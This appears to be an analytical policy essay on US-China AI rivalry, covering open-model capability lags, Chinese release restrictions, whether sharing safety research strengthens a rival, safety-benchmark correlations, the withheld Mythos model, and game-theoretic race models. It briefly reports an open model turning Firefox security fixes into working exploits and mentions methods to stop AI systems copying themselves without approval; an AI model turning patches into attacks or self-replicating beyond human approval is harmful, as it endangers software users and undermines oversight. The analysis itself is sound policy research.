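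Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four.

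For hacking, AISI's tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months on its own cyber index in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its result, so these figures can't show how long a restriction would hold in biology.

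Suppose an American company announces in January that it is withholding a model with a new hacking skill. Based on AISI's figures, anyone could download an equally skilled model between May and August. With a six-month lag, a hospital system that replaces its software steadily over a year would have replaced half of it when the skill became public. Withholding the model gains time for repairs, but it can't permanently keep criminals from getting the skill.

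The actual period could be longer or shorter. AISI notes that the lag it measured doesn't predict how quickly open models will match an unusually large advance such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with models from January or February, so by this measure it had not caught up with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model may lengthen the lag because competitors can't train on its outputs, while a leak or theft of the model would end the lag immediately.

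The time also helps defenders less if their repairs help attackers. Publishing the code of a security fix reveals the flaw, which attackers can exploit until users receive the update. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who use the months before an open model arrives to find and repair flaws must therefore also get the repairs onto users' computers quickly.

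### Chinese developers begin to hold back

By late 2026, China's leading companies no longer published everything they built. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

Moonshot's approach shows how far a company can reduce misuse while still publishing its model. It removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are right, filtering noticeably reduced the model's hacking ability without ruining the product.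 But the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of open models' hacking ability without stopping it.

Filtering should be harder to undo than a refusal, because the user would have to teach the model the missing skills. But it also makes the model less useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

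In December DeepSeek announced a policy that could keep its most capable models closed. It sorts each new model by its abilities in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek may publish a model after routine checks if it is weaker than the best open models. A model that matches or beats the best open ones but falls short of the best closed ones needs a further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee. If a model equals the best closed ones in even one of the four areas, DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety before it publishes the weights.

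These levels depend on what other companies have built, not on how much harm a model could do. Suppose a score of 100 on some test marks the point at which a model can help an amateur shut down a hospital, and the best closed models reach it in January. A DeepSeek model that scored 100 that month would face the strictest rule. If the best closed models reached 110 by July, the same model would drop to the middle level, although it could do just as much damage. The committee might still refuse to publish it. Moonshot similarly aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Such rules keep open models behind closed ones, so an American company that advances the frontier also raises the level of danger allowed in open models.

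Withholding a dangerous model also achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable one. If eight of China's nine leading developers withheld such a model and the ninth published one two months later, the eight would have delayed its availability by only two months. They might also lose customers, since businesses that need to run a model on their own computers would switch to the ninth.

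A law could bind all nine. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls on 40 technologies, which were not yet in force in mid-November, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Besides the ban on attack tools, the draft could restrict the use abroad of models the government considers "world-leading". People abroad can download published weights, so a strict version might end the open release of China's best models. American developers would still be free to publish theirs. A lasting limit would have to set the level of danger above which nobody may publish a model's weights, and bind every company able to build such a model, in the United States as well as China.

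## Whether safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening a rival

American and Chinese experts would have to compare how they measure danger before agreeing on a level above which nobody may publish a model. This is risky for the country with the better tests, because a good test of whether a model can break into a bank's network also helps a developer who wants to build a model that can. Talks on AI safety could therefore strengthen a rival even if they leave out chips.

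### How safety work leaks capability

In its commentary of January 2025, RAND describes three ways in which safety work can end up making a rival's systems more capable.

Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, serve both safety and capabilities from the start. RAND notes that a developer can use this method to teach a model the values of freedom and equality, or Chinese Communist Party ideology. A country that gave its rival a better version of it would also improve the rival's products.

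A safety test can also become training material. Suppose a test gives a model 500 hacking problems and automatically checks whether each attack worked. One developer might run it to find out whether the model is dangerous, but another could run it thousands of times and train the model to repeat whatever worked. A rival could learn from the testers' methods even without seeing the problems, because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products.

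The third way safety knowledge can strengthen a rival takes longer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a model, mainly to help developers show that a system is safe enough for its purpose. In a few cases, according to RAND, their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. The resulting systems are no safer, but they need less computing power, which helps Chinese developers whose access to chips the United States restricts. Officials can't easily screen for this kind of leak because nobody knows in advance which findings will suggest a more efficient design.

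One argument for sharing safety knowledge is that China's researchers will discover most of it anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Sheehan says the next advance in testing may come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with much less computing power. In that case, the United States would lose something by refusing to exchange knowledge.

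RAND concludes that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management, incident reporting, and "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities call for more concern. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

Bucknall and colleagues are less wary of technical subjects than RAND. They consider four areas in which people have proposed cooperation:

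- verification mechanisms, which are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used;
- protocols, which are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident;
- infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research;
- evaluations, meaning methods for testing what a model can do and how it behaves.

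For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI anywhere, whether it would help the rival in particular, and whether it would expose other secrets. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. They also ask whether a partner could use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Their ratings follow.

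| Area | Advances the best AI anywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner openings to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

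Rivals can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk of strengthening each other, because confirming a claim about a system doesn't improve the system. Inspectors can establish how much computing power a company used without anyone learning how to train a better model. Governments can also agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

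Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre might notice how its security works, and a partner might hide a flaw in the verification code so that it can fake compliance later. The partners could make such a flaw harder to hide by publishing the code and paying rewards to anyone who finds one. The Joint Verification Experiment is a Cold War precedent for working with a rival on verification. In it, American and Soviet experts worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements.

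David Sacks and Chris McGuire both object that nobody could verify an AI agreement with China. If Bucknall and colleagues are right that a distrustful government can join research on verification at fairly low risk, this objection is a reason to begin with that research. However, they describe methods for verifying the use of computing power as "nascent".

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For the same reason, they add little to anyone's knowledge of how to make a model safe, though they may lead a careless developer to take precautions that others already take. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have often used international standard-setting to favour their own industries.

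Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has so many uses. Computers meant for safety research could also train a more capable model, although a partner using the same system would have a better chance of noticing.

The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. Experts can compare tests for biased answers without revealing anything sensitive, but they can't do the same with tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Software for running tests is easier to share than the most sensitive tests themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say that sharing Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, probably reveals no secrets. Some tests of dangerous skills may also be worth discussing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, calls some of this research an "area of mutual interest".

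These ratings complicate Xiao's four first steps. The exchanges on evaluation are the most useful step for making systems safer, but they carry more risk of leaks than the talks on terminology and incidents, which fall mostly under protocols, where the risk is low.

The ratings are also judgements, and terms such as "minimal" and "moderate" are not tied to numbers. Bucknall and colleagues did not study the benefits of cooperation and do not claim to have found the best area for it. A subject could get the lowest rating in every column and still not be worth cooperating on. They say that cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations is harder, but not that governments should avoid it.

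### Do safety tests measure safety?

Researchers have studied part of the problem by measuring how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their general capability. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, two countries working together to raise scores on it may really be working on capability.

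Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on a dozen capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. The score was the weighted sum that best captured how the models differed, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

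| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get round its safeguards | −42.8% |
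| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlates more strongly with capability than many capability benchmarks do with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

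Their results suggest which methods are worth sharing. A rival's models will probably avoid more misconceptions as they become more capable, so the United States would gain little by helping with that. But the more capable models in this sample were no better at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A good method for either problem could give a rival a benefit it would not get just by making its models more capable.

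A correlation between safety and capability across models can't show, however, whether a particular safety method also makes a model more capable. Capable models may be no harder to trick than weak ones, even if the training that makes a model harder to trick also makes it more useful. To find out, researchers would have to measure one model's safety and capability before and after applying the method.

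Newer research partly supports this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and found that scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with scores on capability benchmarks than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Scores on benchmarks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or wrongly refuses harmless ones, were not closely correlated with capability.

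*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A rival that adopted a stricter refusal method might therefore end up with a less useful product. The paper also found that no single quantity could summarise how safe a model was, so it used three: how strictly the model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on the context. A model's strictness barely predicted its truthfulness.

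The evidence is less settled for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of an agent's actions and classify its behaviour as safe or unsafe. When safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the same answers were scored only on how well models recognised the safe records. Under R-Judge's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.

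### When sharing pays

Sheehan thinks Americans would want even an adversary to adopt, for example, a method that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He admits that working out how to test for a capability is sometimes close to working out how to build it, so he wants officials to watch the balance between safety and capability closely.

A simple calculation shows what his example depends on. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe, and *V* the cost of that catastrophe to the country that shares the method. Let *W* be the yearly cost to that country of each 1% by which the rival's AI becomes more capable. If "25% safer" means that the chance of catastrophe falls by a quarter, the expected benefit of sharing is 0.25*pV* a year and the cost is 2*W*. Sharing pays if:

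0.25*pV* > 2*W*

If *p* is 4%, the method reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3%, and sharing is worthwhile when *V* is more than 200 times *W*. If *p* is 0.4%, *V* must be more than 2,000 times *W*.

Suppose two American officials agree about the method and agree that a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad as a 1% gain in Chinese capability. If one puts *p* at 4% and the other puts it at 0.4%, only the first should want to share the method. They could also agree on *p* but disagree about *W*. Someone who expects a slightly better Chinese model to decide a war will set *W* very high, while someone who thinks China will catch up anyway will set it low. Knowing more about the method would not settle either disagreement.

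The method still matters because some methods add far more capability for each gain in safety than Sheehan's does. If one made a model 2% safer and 25% more capable, even with *p* at 4% the harm from a catastrophe, *V*, would have to exceed 31,250 times *W* for sharing to be worthwhile. *V* also depends on where the harm occurs. It is close to zero for an accident that stays inside China, such as a self-driving car crash, so the United States would need some other reason to help.

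Whether Chinese researchers would find a method anyway has less effect on the calculation than it seems to. If they would find it in six months, sharing it now lowers risk for six months but also raises capability for six months. The benefit and the harm shrink by the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change. RAND's worry about a short lead amounts to a claim that *W* would be unusually high in those months.

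The formula would be hard to use. Since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no single scale of safety, an official would have to work out which danger a method reduces by 25%. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it.

Sharing some safety methods may not strengthen a rival at all. Developers can use unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model, to make the model less knowledgeable about biological hazards. If China adopted a better way of doing this, its models would lose some capability, so the United States would have little reason to keep the method secret. The difficulty would be persuading Chinese developers to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

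### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Sharing this design adds almost nothing to a rival's capabilities, because the locks don't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate.

An accidental or unauthorised detonation in any country threatens peace everywhere, as Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer*, so the United States had a reason to share such locks with every nuclear state. It did not share them with Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that greater control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness and so raise the total risk.

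RAND also stresses prior contact between experts, which the United States had with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan or China. It concludes that American officials should meet Chinese AI specialists now, even if both sides only restate what they already agree on, so that the officials know whom to approach when there is something worth sharing.

An AI equivalent of the lock would have to reduce a danger without making the system more capable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest methods that reliably keep an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. They think one state could share these methods with another if the methods lowered the overall risk and sharing them revealed no commercial or military secrets.

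Many other AI safety methods, unlike locks on nuclear weapons, also make the technology more useful. A lock does not change how much damage a weapon does, but an AI agent that reliably stays within its instructions is a better agent, and a general may be willing to use it where an unreliable one would be too dangerous. RAND expects armed forces to use AI more widely as it becomes more controllable, which would make China a more formidable competitor.

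### Claude Mythos and China's defenders

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI that identifies software vulnerabilities can strengthen attackers as well as defenders. This makes it hard to share software defences safely with a rival, and in 2026 Claude Mythos made whether to share them with China a practical question.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said that some of the model's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic therefore had no separate defensive component to hand over. Anyone given access so they could repair software would also be using one of the most capable models in the world.

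Anthropic selected organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, for a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institution, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

On 12 June the US government made part of the choice for Anthropic by ordering it to restrict foreign access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to the public three days earlier. It responded to the order by withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone and halting further release of Mythos 5.

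The order also affected friendly countries. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, but that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access it had been promised. Two weeks later, Washington allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions benefited, and that officials remained concerned about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. By mid-July, Fable 5 was free of export controls, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users.

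Giving Chinese defenders access to Mythos differs greatly from sharing a method that makes a rival's models 2% more capable, because the defenders can use the whole model. Anthropic could monitor a Chinese bank's use of Mythos and cut off its access, but the bank could keep its knowledge of any flaws it had found in other people's software. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo as calling such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

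The refusal also has drawbacks. Criminals who break into a Chinese bank can use what they steal anywhere, and exclusion gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own tools. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late June, while the restrictions were still in force, 360 Security in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo each launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Mythos. These launches don't prove that the models are as good as Mythos. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that people in China privately feared the American model they could not use, which suggests that they did not regard the local alternatives as equal to it.

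China can get some of the benefit of Mythos without having access to the model. Mythos found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free video and sound library that programmers worldwide use in their products, and Chinese users can install the repair like anyone else. An agreement to warn Chinese companies promptly about flaws in software used in both China and the United States would extend this benefit, while giving China much less capability than access to Mythos would. Attackers can study a repair once it is published, so Chinese users would be safer if they received it at the same time as Americans.

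That would not help with software that only Chinese organisations use, since no Glasswing member has a reason to examine it. Anthropic could in principle run Mythos on that software and send its owners a list of flaws. But the owners would have to show their code to an American company and trust it not to pass the flaws to American intelligence agencies. Alibaba, which banned its staff from using Claude over an alleged backdoor, would be unlikely to agree.

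## Whether safety measures lower total risk while the race goes on

A country that learns to make its AI safer may then use more of it, use it sooner, or use it for riskier work, so total risk may stay the same or even rise. American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan when they decided not to share the design of nuclear locks.

An invented example shows how much deployment must grow to cancel a safety gain. Suppose a country's yearly risk of catastrophe is the hazard per unit of capability multiplied by the number of units it deploys. If the hazard is 2% per unit and the country deploys 5 units, the risk is 10%. A new method halves the hazard to 1%. If the country then deploys 8 units, the risk falls to 8%. At 10 units it is 10% again, and at 12 units it rises to 12%.

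Total risk falls only if deployment grows by a smaller factor than the hazard shrinks. A method that halves the hazard breaks even when deployment doubles, and one that cuts it by a quarter breaks even when deployment grows by a third. Sheehan's example of a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable lowers total risk unless developers respond by deploying about 30% more.

The rule treats every unit as equally dangerous. If the extra units go to riskier work, such as running a power grid, the break-even point comes sooner. The rule also leaves out the benefits of the extra capability. A country might reasonably accept the old level of risk in return for better medicines, but its rival would bear the same risk and might get none of the medicines.

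### How developers respond to safer methods

Economists call this response risk compensation. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety device without eliminating it, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition makes the effect stronger, because a company that takes more risk may also beat its rivals.

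The article explains a mathematical model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, each company can build a more capable system by accepting a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough lets the company make its system safer without losing performance, or more capable without adding risk. Competition pushes the company towards performance, which can cancel the whole gain in safety.

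At some point, though, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company that has reached that point can't turn a safety breakthrough into more performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Small safety improvements therefore help most among reckless companies, because cautious ones still have room to speed up. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could in theory raise total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

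*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, found such an increase in a different model. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait or deploy the technology at any level up to its own. If it deploys the most powerful version it can build, the chance of a disaster that harms both states is δ₀. A version one level below its knowledge has a smaller chance of disaster, δ₁, but is less likely to win. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work.

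The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states, a number between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both −1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of the draft's examples, *e* is 0.3, δ₁ is 5% and one state starts a level ahead. If δ₀ is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If δ₀ is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Suppose researchers cut δ₀ from 21% to 16% and the other settings stay the same. Each full deployment is now safer, but the states stop holding back, and the chance of a disaster before the race ends rises from about 4% to about 17%.

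These settings are not estimates of real values. Larger improvements would eventually bring the risk down again. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes withhold results until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or make a weaker version safer so that states use it instead. They also find that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous technology.

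Two companies could also respond by developing the technology further than they otherwise would. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop, and each step might cause a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Stopping ends the danger, and the firms keep earning from what they have built. In one version, the disaster rate starts at λ and grows exponentially at rate κ. If *b* is the rate at which further progress raises a firm's profits when the two are level, the latest time at which they stop is:

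*T* = (1/κ) ln(*b*/λ)

At that moment the disaster rate has risen to *b*, so the danger of continuing cancels the gain. A safer method lowers the rate at every stage, so the firms continue for longer, until it reaches *b* again. The danger they accumulate along the way is (*b* − λ)/κ, which grows as λ falls.

If *b* is 0.8 and κ is 0.4, both values the paper uses, and λ is 0.2, firms that go to the limit stop after 3.5 units of time and have a 78% chance of disaster. Halving λ makes them continue for 5.2 units and raises the chance to 83%. The firms are better off on average because they expect more profit from continuing longer, but anyone who shares the danger without sharing the profit is worse off.

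Safety work is much more effective in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs working toward a fixed goal, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts half its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety. They reach the goal in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before then. Requiring every lab to put 25% into safety would lower that chance to 53.6%. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would lengthen the time to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%.

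The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as an illustration. The benefit of safety spending also depends on the assumption that half of researchers' normal progress needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the amount they get. Five times the computing power would therefore make them learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

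Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

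The results differ mainly because different things hold the developers back. If they are already going as fast and as far as they can, a safer method reduces total risk, because they have little room to respond. If fear of a disaster is holding them back, a safer method removes some of that fear, and they may speed up. The effect of sharing a method with China therefore depends on whether Chinese developers are limited by chips and money or by caution. A company that can't get enough chips can't easily cancel out a safety improvement by deploying more AI.

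Safer methods can also make restraint easier to agree on. In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, *g*. The fastest that a firm can develop AI is 1, and *g* is less than that. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome for two firms that start level with safety depends on two cutoffs:

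- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other;
- above (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer a stable strategy, but keeping pace with safety is.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI, the cutoffs for λ are 0.5 and 1, so restraint fails because λ is below both. If safety advances at 0.8 of the maximum, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and restraint becomes possible because the firms have less to gain by outpacing safety research. An agreement is then workable, but the firms still have to reach it, since λ lies between the new cutoffs and they could still race if each expected the other to.

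### A rival that is behind but still has a chance

McGuire wants the United States to get much further ahead of China. Stafford and colleagues found that a large gap can be either safer or more dangerous than a close race. A state that is behind may deploy the most powerful technology it has before it understands the risks, because it will probably lose if it waits. If it caught up, it could build an equally powerful version more safely.

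Whether a state cuts corners depends largely on enmity, *e*, and on the chance, *w*, that a single attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. The state will cut corners only if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning that way.

| Enmity multiplied by *w* | Which is more dangerous? |
|---|---|
| Above a threshold τ | One state being ahead |
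| Between 2δ₁ and τ | A tie |
| 2δ₁ or less | Neither, because both states wait until the technology is safe |

The value 2δ₁ comes from the choice that two tied states face. If both wait, each will lose the race half the time, for an average loss of *e*/2. An attempt with the safer version ends the race with probability *w*, which avoids that loss, but it also carries a probability δ₁ of a disaster with a loss of 1. The attempt is worthwhile when *we*/2 is greater than δ₁, or equivalently when *we* is greater than 2δ₁. The threshold τ has no simple formula like this. The pattern in the table holds only when δ₁ is low and δ₀ is neither very low nor very high.

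China looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one, since its best AI systems are only months behind. Enmity is harder to measure, but Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China led in AI suggests that it is high, at least in Washington. If both readings are right, the present gap could be more dangerous than a tie. McGuire's longer lead might make things safer by leaving China too far behind to gamble. But it could also worsen China's position while leaving it with systems good enough to gamble with. Nobody knows how far behind a country must be before it gives up.

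*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards act recklessly. People played a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and the experimenters varied how risky the unsafe choice was. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Players in a laboratory game can't stand in for a government, but the result shows that real people can also behave like the perfectly rational states in the model.

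Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help the laggard or the leader. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, because in their model more enmity never makes a disaster less likely. They suggest institutions that build trust between the rivals, which is also one aim of the exchanges Xiao proposes.

### What rivals learn from talking

Each country may also learn from safety talks how capable the other's systems are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that such knowledge can increase the danger. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.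 Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is again enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs ε/*n*. The teams settle where gain and cost are equal:

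*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this value is above 1, the teams choose total safety. They take fewer precautions when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and more when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the greatest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/*e*, again with a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind cuts corners, while one with a long lead has no need to. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

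| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but governments already know a good deal about their own companies, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two rows. Learning about the rival raises the risk in the first column, where enmity is as high as the model allows, and lowers it in the second.

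Talks might also reduce enmity. If they reveal everyone's capability but halve *e* from 1 to 0.5, with μ still at 2, the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and agreeing on common aims, so their work gives no general reason to avoid dialogue.

Their result about information depends on the assumption that the team with even the slightest advantage wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives a formula for the chance that a team wins when its performance is ahead by *d*:

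1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If a team is 0.2 ahead, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In a draft paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the danger unless races are very decisive. In one of their examples, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. They suggest that races are more decisive when progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive when researchers don't know which methods will work.

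The United States and China are close in AI capabilities by most estimates, so safety talks might do them more harm than good. But each country already knows about the other's capabilities from the models the other's companies have released, so talks would add little to that knowledge unless they covered unreleased systems.

Information about unreleased systems also helps to sustain restraint if the race lasts long enough for each side to respond to the other. In the second model from Fudenberg and Koh, two firms may slow down because each expects that if it cheats, the other will resume racing. When a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out, so it gains more from cheating. The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include this effect, because each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others.

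More openness isn't always better, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. A firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for proof before stopping itself. When both firms moderately trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make an agreement to stop early unworkable, although very fast detection makes it workable again.

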